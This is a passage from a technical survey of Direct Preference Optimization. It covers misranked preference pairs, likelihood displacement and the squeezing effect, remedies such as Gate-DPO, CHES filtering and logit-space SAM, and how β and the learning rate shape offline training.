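| 1 nat | 0.644 | 0.688 |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 0.644 |
| 50 nats | 0.0067 | 0.474 |
| 458 nats | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.010 |

A smaller β makes the required loss look less extreme, but the policy still has to shift the log-ratio by the same number of nats.

The last row comes from a real HH-RLHF conversation in which the user has been asking about VPN services and says they will look up reviews. The chosen response is a long paragraph on how to compare providers, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." Pythia's reference model gave the rejected response a log-probability 457.6 nats higher. At the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, the loss on this pair averaged 3.05 over the three seeds. Two other hard pairs, in which the rejected response led by 423 and 419 nats, had average losses of 2.2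 and 0.95. A loss above 0.693 means a negative margin, so in at least some of the runs, training had moved these pairs in the wrong direction. The loss did not fall on such pairs, though it fell on average over the dataset.

### Pairs that the optimum would also misrank

A pair can have a good margin and still be misranked, so the low ranking accuracies do not necessarily mean that optimisation failed. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the orderings by margin and by probability agreed on only about half of the pairs after DPO. *Reward accuracy*, the share of pairs with a positive margin, can therefore be high while ranking accuracy stays low.

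Response length accounts for much of the difference. Each extra token lowers a response's probability, and people usually choose the longer response. If each token lowers the log-probability by one nat on average, a chosen response that is 50 tokens longer has a log-probability 50 nats lower. This is why ranking accuracy can be below the 50% expected by chance. On the test split of another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, every model that Chen and colleagues tested, tuned or not, scored between 23% and 25%, and length normalisation raised this to between 40% and 46%. Normalising doesn't fully solve the problem because nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalised distribution, so a model's normalised ranking may not reflect what it would write.

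If 80% of raters prefer a response that starts 50 nats behind, and β is 0.1, the optimum moves the log-ratio by 13.9 nats and leaves the preferred response about 36 nats behind. A policy that reached this optimum would follow the loss perfectly but still rank the pair incorrectly. At β = 0.1, the optimum would reverse the VPN pair only if people preferred the long answer by odds of nearly 10²⁰ to one.

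Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generalise this in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. If the reference model's log-probability lead for the rejected response exceeds the reward gap divided by β, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective favours the rejected response. They conclude that DPO and reward maximisation then optimise fundamentally different objectives. This doesn't follow when the labels reflect the true preference probabilities. DPO's derivation uses only the reward gap, which doesn't depend on which response $\pi^*$ makes more likely, so both methods have the same optimal log-ratio and leave the pair misranked. The methods do differ when each pair has only one label, because the DPO loss then has no finite minimiser and training would eventually make the chosen response more likely in any pair that the model can fit.

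The proposed remedy adds a term to the objective that rewards ranking the pairs correctly. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by another language model, from 25.1% to 26.6%. If misranked pairs were the main limit on DPO's performance, one would expect a larger gain.

### Stopping before the pairs are fitted

HH-RLHF has a single judgement per pair, so fully minimising the DPO loss would mean ranking every pair correctly. The models fell far short of this because Chen and colleagues assessed each one at its lowest held-out loss, which most GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached at the end of the first epoch. Ranking accuracy on the training pairs improved substantially long after the held-out loss had started to rise.

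These models could therefore fit many more of the pairs than they had by the usual stopping point. Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the DPO objective, which they consider badly suited to correcting rankings. But the same evidence fits a simpler explanation, in which the optimiser was still making progress and the researchers stopped it because further fitting made predictions on new pairs worse. Ranking the training pairs correctly is also not the final goal, and past a certain point in the Pythia run the win rate fell while ranking accuracy was still rising.

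Yuan and colleagues describe a different obstacle, which they call *premature satisfaction*, where the gradient on a pair shrinks as soon as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the ranking is still wrong. In their example, β is 1, the reference model favours the rejected response by 3 nats and the policy favours it by 1. The gradient factor has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. But at β = 0.1, the factor in the same example is 0.45, so the effect is small for mild errors. It becomes severe only for errors of tens of nats. A pair that starts 50 nats behind has a factor of 0.0067 by the time it reaches the correct order.

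### Pairs that some models don't learn

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, looked for preference pairs that are hard to learn in every training run. For each of 300 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a large dataset with preferences labelled by GPT-4, they recorded the training step after which the margin stayed above 0.4. They used four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and trained each on ten different subsets of data. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time. The earliest pairs took a single step and the latest took more than 900.

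Gao and colleagues found that training on hard preference pairs, those with high held-out loss, made models worse. They trained four models on only the easier half of UltraFeedback or the easiest 60% of a smaller dataset, and all four did better than with the full data. Including the hard pairs from UltraFeedback lowered the win rate by 9.4% on average.

They then tested other explanations on one 7-billion-parameter model. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help, and neither did mixing random pairs into every batch or changing the learning rate. The learning-rate test is the most relevant, because a badly set optimiser is the simplest explanation for pairs that never improve. The label test is weaker, because mislabelling could still be part of the problem. If a quarter of the hard pairs had wrong labels, for example, flipping all the hard pairs' labels would correct that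 quarter and make the rest wrong.

Gao and colleagues' explanation is that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on data sorted from easy to hard and estimated where the win rate peaked. The peak came at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. These percentages are rough, because they come from curves fitted to scattered results and a reward model judged the answers. "Capacity" more likely means the ability to recognise subtle reasons for a preference, which would let larger models apply what they learn from a hard pair to new prompts. It can't mean storage, because a model with billions of weights could probably memorise all of the roughly 7,000 pairs in the dataset.

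### When no setting of the weights matches the optimum

A policy can also reach the exact minimum of the loss and still be worse than the model it started from. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show this in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, using a policy with one trainable parameter, θ. The reference model gives equal probability to three possible responses, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy's logits for them are θ, −θ and 0, so raising the probability of the first response relative to the third always lowers the probability of the second, which has the highest reward.

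No value of θ reproduces all three reward gaps, so the minimum of the DPO loss depends on how often each pair appears in the data. With β = 1, if nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third, the minimum is at θ = 1, where the margin between those two equals their reward gap of 1. If nearly all are between the first and the second, the minimum is at θ = −0.5.

| | First response (reward 1) | Second response (reward 2) | Third response (reward 0) | Average reward |
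|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Mostly first against third | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| Mostly first against second | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |

In the second row, the policy reverses the order of the two best responses and gets a lower average reward than the reference model. Neither better optimisation nor more data with the same mix of pairs would help. DPO is *misspecified* in this example, in the statistical sense that no value of the policy's one parameter makes its implied rewards (β times the log-probability changes) match the true ones. A policy gradient on the same policy, given accurate rewards, would raise the average reward.

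It is unclear how far this applies to language models. They have far fewer weights than there are possible prompts and responses, so they can't represent every reward function. But they typically have far more weights than there are training pairs, as Gopalan and colleagues note, so they can probably fit the pairs they train on. Misspecification is therefore a poor explanation for the misranked training pairs in the Pythia run. It could matter more for prompts outside the training data, where fitting one preference changes the probabilities of other responses.

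AuxDPO is meant to fix this misspecification by adding a free variable for every training response to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on UltraFeedback with each method and tested for ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers. DPO raised accuracy by 14% over the starting model and AuxDPO by 32%. AuxDPO's larger gain would be expected if misspecification were the problem, but the extra variables could also help by absorbing noisy labels.

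### Later evidence on rankings

DPO did much better in the same experiments when the test pairs resembled the training pairs. When Gopalan and colleagues trained on 80% of RewardBench 2 and tested on the rest, DPO raised ranking accuracy by 56% for Llama 3.1 8B, 77% for Llama 3.2 1B and 55% for Qwen3 0.6B. When they trained on UltraFeedback instead, the changes were +14%, +14% and −8%. These results show that DPO can reorder many pairs, so the small changes that Chen and colleagues found for Zephyr and Tulu 2 may be due in large part to unfamiliar test data. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) likewise found that every preference method it tested on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models brought their rankings closer to the target order.

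The closest repeat of the original measurement gave a less encouraging result. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, with DPO for one epoch on UltraFeedback, after which it ranked 55.9% of the evaluation pairs correctly. They also tried HyPO, a modified loss that treats the reference model as neutral wherever it favours the rejected response, so the gradient stays strong until the ranking is right. HyPO raised accuracy to 60.4% but still left about 40% of pairs misranked, so DPO's gradient weakening too early explains only a small part of the shortfall. The result comes from a single run, and none of these later experiments used a model with more than 14 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

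It is also unclear how much misranked pairs affect what a model writes. The loss does not determine how likely a policy is to give responses outside the pairs. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives an example in which a policy can lower the loss and rank the pair correctly, yet still usually give a third response that people like far less.

Win rates don't show whether correcting misranked pairs is worthwhile either. HyPO gives these pairs more weight and beat DPO in 55.9% of direct comparisons. *FocalPO* (2025) instead shifts weight towards pairs that the model already ranks correctly, on the grounds that DPO can't correct the misranked ones. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, it also beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with all four starting models. For Llama 3 8B, its length-controlled win rate was 27.2%, against 24.3% for DPO.

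## Why can the loss fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely?

In the worked example, DPO corrected the ranking of the pair, but the chosen response lost almost two thirds of its probability. By 2024 several teams had reported this effect, called likelihood displacement, in real training runs, where the log-probabilities of both responses tended to fall. The DPO loss doesn't penalise this, so whether it happens depends on how a gradient step that lowers one response's probability affects the other's.

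### How one step moves both responses

The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m), and only the policy's own two log-probabilities in the margin depend on the weights. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, the chain rule gives the downhill direction introduced earlier:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_w - g_l).$$

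Plain gradient descent moves the weights by the learning rate α times this. For a small step, a response's log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with that movement:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \alpha\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big),$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx \alpha\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big).$$

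Subtracting the second line from the first gives $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$ times a positive factor, so a small enough step on a pair never narrows its margin. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever $g_w \cdot g_l > \|g_w\|^2$. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) derive this condition in *Gradient-Gated DPO*.

The dot product is large when the same changes to the weights would make both responses more likely. This is common, because both responses answer the same prompt, pass through the same network and often share words. The rejected response's gradient must also be longer than the chosen response's gradient for the dot product to exceed $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$, the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected one in proportion to 2 − 5 = −3, so the margin grows although both responses become less likely.

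DPO gives the two gradients equal weight, but their lengths can differ greatly. The gradient of a token's log-probability shrinks towards zero as the token becomes certain and stays large while the token is unlikely. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses therefore shortens $g_w$ before DPO begins, so the rejected response's gradient can dominate the step.

### A three-token example

A language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the *hidden embedding*. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, its *unembedding*, and the token's logit is the dot product of the two lists. Since all tokens share the same hidden embedding, changing the hidden embedding to lower one token's logit also changes the others.

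Suppose a model can answer only "No", "Never" or "Yes", and its hidden embedding is a single number h. The unembeddings are 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes", so a higher h favours the negative answers. Fixed offsets in the logits set the starting probabilities to 85%, 5% and 10%, respectively. The training pair prefers "No" to "Never", and training changes only h. The DPO update to h is proportional to the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never", 1 − 2 = −1, so every step lowers h. This lowers the logit of "Never" most, but it also lowers the logit of "No" and raises that of "Yes".

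| Total fall in h | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 5% | 10% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 53% | 1.1% | 46% | 0.644 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.1% | 86% | 0.598 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.006% | 98% | 0.554 |

If each token had its own trainable logit, the gradient would raise the logit of "No", lower that of "Never" and leave that of "Yes" unchanged. At the same final loss of 0.554, "No" would have a probability of 97%. The probability of "No" therefore falls in this example only because of the shared h. Real training also updates the unembeddings, which directly raises the logit of "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

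The model in the table follows its loss only in the weak sense that the loss falls. After three units of movement, the loss has fallen by only 20%. If "No" has a reward of 1 and the other answers 0, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective gives "No" a probability above 99.99%, but the trained model gives it 2%. More steps would widen this gap, because in this model the loss approaches zero as the probability of "Yes" approaches 100%.

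### Displacement with one prompt and one token

Real models behave similarly in an experiment almost as small. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used prompts that present a statement and ask for a one-token answer on whether the model agrees. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens for one epoch, then trained each with DPO on a single random prompt. They repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table averages the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during each run, so in some runs the probability may have ended above its lowest point.

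| Model | Preference in training | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", a variant of "No" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
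| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every case. Earlier papers had attributed such drops to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, multi-token responses or the supervised stage. These runs used one prompt and one-token answers, so interference and response length can't be the cause. The drop also occurred in models that skipped the supervised stage, and when IPO replaced DPO.

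Razin and colleagues explain these results with the geometry of the unembeddings. They treat the hidden embeddings as freely trainable, like the unembeddings, and study training in the limit of very small steps. When each answer is a single token, a large dot product between the preferred and rejected unembeddings pushes the preferred token's probability down. So do other likely tokens whose unembeddings point in the direction of the preferred unembedding minus the rejected one. The tokens best aligned with this direction gain the most probability. Unembeddings tend to encode meaning, so if "No" is preferred to "Never", the subtraction can cancel much of the negation they share and leave a direction that favours "Yes".

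### Which pairs cause it

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter too, because the model computes a new one at each position. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score of a pair as

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

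The score has the same form as the condition for the chosen response's probability to fall, with sums of hidden embeddings in place of gradients. In the exact theory, each pair of positions has its own coefficient, which depends on the model's next-token probabilities. The score sets all these coefficients to one because they were mostly positive in the models and datasets tested. Computing the score takes one pass through the data and no training.

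To test the score, the researchers sorted preference datasets by CHES, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles and trained on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order, with higher scores giving larger falls in the likelihood of the chosen responses. In low-scoring subsets, that likelihood rose. The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict the falls, so pairs with similar wording are not necessarily the ones that cause displacement. The similarity of the responses' final hidden embeddings did not predict the falls either.

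Response length affects the score. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. High-scoring pairs therefore often have a rejected response that is longer than the chosen one. Razin and colleagues normalised the score for length when they used it to filter data, to avoid selecting pairs mainly by length.

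### Training on refusals that produced compliance

In a more worrying experiment from the same paper, Razin and colleagues trained models with the sole aim of making them refuse unsafe requests. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, they sampled two responses from the model being trained. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose the preferred one. The starting models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

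After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Training on the better of two refusals moved probability from refusing to complying. Training only on pairs with two non-refusals had the same effect.

The size of the drop varies a lot between replications. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, followed this design with Gemma 2B IT, training for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.000001. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 77.0%. This 3.5-point drop is much smaller than the 25.7-point one, and it is unclear which difference in training explains the gap.

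### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a different explanation, based on the softmax. If training only pushes down a rejected token, and each token has its own free logit, a gradient step of size s lowers the rejected token's logit by s(1 − p), where p is its probability, and raises every other token's logit by s times that other token's probability. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. Because the softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to one, a token whose logit rose by less than the others' can lose probability even though training never pushed it down.

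The table shows one step with s = 1 in two cases, without any upward push on the chosen token.

| | Most likely token | Chosen token | Rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely rejected token, before | 84.9% | 15% | 0.1% |
| After | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.02% |
| Likely rejected token, before | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| After | 74.7% | 13.7% | 11.7% |

In the first case, the rejected token has almost no probability left to lose, so nearly all of the probability gained by the most likely other token comes from the chosen token. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove that the rejected token's probability always falls and that the probability of the most likely other token always rises. They describe their other findings as trends: squeezing is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated on a few tokens and when the rejected token is very unlikely.

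Both conditions are common in off-policy DPO, where other models or people wrote the responses. To look for squeezing in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen 1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the likelihood of the training pairs, paraphrases of both responses, answers to other questions and random sentences. All of these eventually became less likely during DPO. They found the missing probability in the model's most likely next tokens. The summed log-probability of these tokens, taken at each position in the chosen response, rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs in one run. The effect was stronger after a longer supervised stage, as the theory predicts, because that stage makes the distribution more concentrated and the rejected responses less likely.

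On-policy responses should weaken squeezing because they are already fairly likely under the policy. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) describes why this matters for models that answer questions about images. If the model's most likely next token is a false description, it can remain the most likely after off-policy DPO. On-policy training tends to sample the false description as a rejected response and so penalises it directly. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a policy-gradient method, and defines a score that identifies harmful tokens before each update.

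### Two mechanisms behind one symptom

It is more accurate to call likelihood displacement the symptom and squeezing one possible cause, although Luo and colleagues treat them as two names for the same thing. In the one-token experiments, the preferred token started with a probability of at least 0.65, which made it the model's most likely token. Squeezing alone would have raised that probability further, but it fell. Squeezing also doesn't occur in that setting when each token has its own logit. The chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, so the parts of the two gradients that affect other tokens cancel, as Ren and Sutherland acknowledge. The geometry of the embeddings explains these results much better than squeezing does.

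The refusal experiment also fits embedding similarity better than squeezing, because its responses were on-policy, where squeezing should be weak. Squeezing better explains why random sentences and other unrelated text become less likely during off-policy training, which a similarity score for the chosen and rejected responses doesn't address.

The two causes can also work together. Once the responses diverge, their next tokens follow different text, so their gradients no longer cancel exactly. Suppose that at a position in each response the policy strongly favours the same token, and neither response uses that token there. Making either response more likely then takes probability from that token, so the two gradients overlap even if the responses have no words in common. Making the rejected response less likely gives probability back to the token, some of it taken from the chosen response.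 In Razin and colleagues' theory, the coefficients on pairs of positions capture this effect, and CHES leaves it out by setting them all to one. Ren and Sutherland consider the two accounts compatible but leave the details of how they interact to future work.

### The size of the effect in 2026 measurements

Mouiche and Bahi measured displacement in Pythia 410M, a small model from 2023, after five to six epochs of DPO on HH-RLHF. The average log-probability of the chosen response fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected one by 26.35, while the total log-probability of the model's most likely tokens rose by 5.85. The margin before multiplying by β therefore grew by 14.45, which looks like successful training. But the chosen response had become about 150,000 times less likely, which for a 100-token response is equivalent to lowering each token's probability by only about 11%.

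The change was much smaller in other models. On the same data, the chosen response fell by 6.24 in Qwen 1.5 7B and by only 0.06 in LLaMA 7B, and on UltraFeedback it rose by 1.13 in LLaMA 7B. The two 7-billion-parameter models differ so much that size can't be the main factor. These figures show that displacement can be large, but they don't show how common it is in current systems, because all of these models are old and small by 2026 standards.

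### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to add a supervised term, −λ log π(y_w | x), to the loss, which pushes up the probability of the chosen response regardless of what happens to the rejected one. In the three-token example, the gradients of the log-probabilities with respect to h are 0.15 for "No" and 1.15 for "Never", so at β = 0.1, λ would have to exceed about 0.33 to stop the probability of "No" from falling at the first step. Pairs with more unequal gradients need a larger λ, but the same λ applies to the whole dataset. The term also changes the objective, because it rewards copying the chosen responses even where the policy could write something better. In the refusal experiment, adding this term prevented the drop in refusals.

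Refusal rates rose more than they did with the supervised term when Razin and colleagues instead filtered the data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Much lighter filtering worked in Luo and colleagues' milder version of the experiment, where refusals on the training prompts rose from 80.5% to 84.6% after they filtered out half of the pairs. Filtering addresses the cause of displacement, but discarding 95% of a dataset is hard to justify when the remaining pairs must teach more than one simple behaviour.

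A third remedy weakens the push against the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) argues that squeezing comes mainly from easy negatives, rejected responses that the model already considers unlikely, because DPO doesn't damp their gradients enough. Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, targets these pairs. It multiplies the rejected response's log-probability change in the margin by a gate

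$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.1)\big),$$

where s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The gate is close to 1 for likely responses, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.007 at s = 0. It reduces the rejected gradient and also slows the growth of the margin, so the chosen response keeps a stronger gradient for longer. A second version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities instead of their mean.

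The results for Pythia 410M on HH-RLHF, in changes of log-probability, include several alternatives:

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO after supervised training on both responses | −12.20 | −23.26 | −20.27 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO (mean) | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO (10th percentile) | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

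Gating stops the chosen response from becoming less likely. Cal-DPO, which pulls each response's log-probability change towards a fixed target, also does this, and IPO comes close, so a finite target achieves most of the gate's effect on this measure. The 10th-percentile gate keeps the rejected term at 44% or more of its normal weight, yet works about as well as the gate that nearly removes the term, which suggests that a moderate rebalancing is enough. It is less clear whether users would notice the difference. Judge models preferred the gated models' answers in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, but on only 30 prompts, too few to distinguish the lower figures from chance.

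Ren and Sutherland's remedy is supervised training on both responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely at the start, so the later push against them should have a weaker squeezing effect. After four epochs of DPO on Qwen 1.5 1.8B, the method won 69% of comparisons with the ordinary procedure when judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% when judged by Claude 3 Haiku. In Mouiche and Bahi's test, it didn't help the chosen response at all, though the likelihood of unrelated responses fell less. Their published margin for that run is 8.86, but the two changes in the table imply 11.06, so at least one figure is probably wrong. *MaPPO* (2025) also softens the push against the rejected response, using prior knowledge about the responses to decide by how much.

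Luo and colleagues change the optimiser instead of the loss or the data. They analyse the softmax and find that training against a rejected token makes the model's errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) counters this by moving the weights a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computing the gradient there and applying it to the original weights. Ordinary SAM nearly doubles the computation, so they perturb only the output layer, which adds 2–3% to the training time. In Pythia 2.8B, this raised the probability of the chosen responses and kept the tokens that were already most likely from gaining probability.

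The method improved output modestly. Adding it to DPO on HH-RLHF raised the win rate against the supervised model from 70.5% to 72.3%, and against the dataset's chosen responses from 56.4% to 60.5%. Of the four values of ρ tested, only 0.0001 beat plain DPO on all four win rates measured across HH-RLHF and a summarisation dataset, and 0.01 was worse on all four. In the refusal experiment, the method raised refusals on the training prompts to 81.4%, slightly above the starting model, and to 93.2% when combined with CHES filtering. The combination beat either method alone, as one would expect if they address different causes.

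### When displacement is harmless

Some fall in the chosen responses is to be expected. After supervised fine-tuning, they may resemble ordinary samples from the reference model, and over such samples the average change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0.$$

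Any policy that differs from the reference model lowers this average, including the optimum $\pi^*$. Chosen responses can still become more likely, because they are the better response in each pair, not random samples, and because a model can fit a finite training set. They did become more likely in LLaMA 7B on UltraFeedback and in the low-CHES subsets. *MaPPO* reports that Rafailov and co-authors concluded from the falling average that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely, which is too strong.

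Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one and *catastrophic* if they are much worse. They suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, since DPO has improved many models there. An open-ended question has many good answers, so a policy can shift probability from one to another without getting worse. Refusal training is riskier because the alternative to a refusal may be a harmful answer.

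The size of the drop in the preferred answer's probability doesn't show whether the drop is harmful. In the one-token experiments, the largest drop was harmless. The probability of Llama 3 8B's "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability moved to other spellings of "yes". The smallest drop was 0.21, for Gemma 2B's "No", yet some of that probability moved to the opposite answers "yes" and "Yeah".

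## How much do the learning rate and β decide the result in offline training?

Offline training uses a fixed set of preference pairs. Once the pairs are ready, the main settings left to choose are the learning rate and β. The learning rate limits how far the weights can move in one step, and β determines which pairs still influence that step. Changing one setting can affect the result a lot or very little, depending on the value of the other.

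### What β does when Adam sets the step size

At β = 0.1, the weight βσ(−m) on a pair's DPO gradient falls from 0.05 at a margin of 0 to 0.012 at a margin of 2 and 0.0007 at a margin of 5. A pair whose weight has fallen this low is called *saturated*.

Adam largely cancels the β at the front of this weight, though in plain gradient descent that β would act as a second learning rate. The cancellation isn't exact, because Adam adds a constant, ε, to the denominator of its step. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) sets ε to 0.00001 and scales down any gradient whose total length exceeds 1. In a model with a billion parameters, a gradient of length 1 has a typical size of about 0.00003 per parameter, so this ε shortens the step to about 76% of its size without ε, or to 24% if the gradient is ten times smaller. Lowering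 β tenfold could therefore cut the early steps in such a run to about a third, but would make almost no difference with an ε of 0.00000001.

Adam also cancels any fall in weight that all pairs share, after a short delay while its running averages adjust. It doesn't cancel differences in weight between pairs, which depend strongly on β. The table gives the weight, σ(−m), for pairs whose chosen-to-rejected log-ratio has grown by different amounts relative to the reference model.

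| Growth in the log-ratio | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 nats | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
| 50 nats | 0.38 | 0.0067 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

At β = 0.01, a preference pair whose margin has grown by 50 nats still has three quarters of the gradient weight of a pair whose margin hasn't grown, so training keeps widening margins that are already wide. At β = 0.5, the same pair has almost no weight, and the updates come mainly from pairs the model hasn't learned yet.

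β also sets the target when preferences are divided. At 80% agreement, the 14 nats by which the optimum raises the log-ratio at β = 0.1 become 139 at β = 0.01.

The effect of β depends on how much the log-ratios change during training. If the learning rate and the number of steps allow them to grow by only 5 nats, σ(−m) stays between 0.38 and 0.5 for every pair at any β from 0.01 to 0.1, and all these values of β give nearly the same run. If the log-ratios can grow by 50 nats, the runs differ noticeably. β should therefore matter little at a low learning rate and more at a high one.

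Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, argue instead that β only rescales gradients and doesn't change where they reach zero. They overlook the β inside the sigmoid, which moves the zero point from 14 nats to 139 in the example above. Their claim also fits badly with their own sweep of DPO on Mistral 7B, a 2023 model. They scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that another language model grades from 1 to 10. Only the model trained with β = 0.01 did fairly well. The others did much worse, and some scored below the supervised model they had started from. The training curves and the results on held-out pairs looked similar for every β, so a developer could not have used them to choose one.

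### SimPO, and β in different units

In 2024 a popular alternative to DPO changed what β multiplies. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model, used the average log-probability per token and required the chosen response to lead by a target margin γ:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big),$$

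where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. Nothing in this loss ties the policy to its starting point. Meng and colleagues relied on a small learning rate, varied training data and the model's own robustness to keep it close, so the learning rate takes over part of the job that β does in DPO. They recommended a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5, and found tuning crucial for every offline method they tested, DPO included.

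DPO's β multiplies a sum over all the tokens of a response, while SimPO's multiplies an average, so SimPO's β of 2.5 can't be compared directly with DPO's usual 0.1. Khorasani and colleagues convert between the two scales when they build a length-normalised version of their own loss. The median response length in their main dataset is 364.5 tokens, so a β of 0.05 on the sum becomes 0.05 × 364.5 = 18.2 on the average. In a dataset with a median of 272 tokens, it becomes 13.6. By the same arithmetic, SimPO's 2.5 corresponds to about 0.007 at 364.5 tokens, which is low by DPO's standards. The conversion matches only the size of the margins, and the two losses still differ because responses vary in length and SimPO has no reference model.

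Their DPO baseline is also a fully documented 2026 recipe. It trains all the weights for 150 steps on batches of 128 pairs, with β at 0.05. The learning rate rises to 1e-6 over the first 20 steps, then stays constant.

### The 2024 grid

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked which method does best without a large hyperparameter search. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, which keeps the reference model but divides each response's log-probability change by the response's length. The grid covered learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00002, one or three epochs, and a range of β and γ for each method. The whole project took about 86,000 GPU hours. A reward model judged the answers to prompts from a dataset not used in training.

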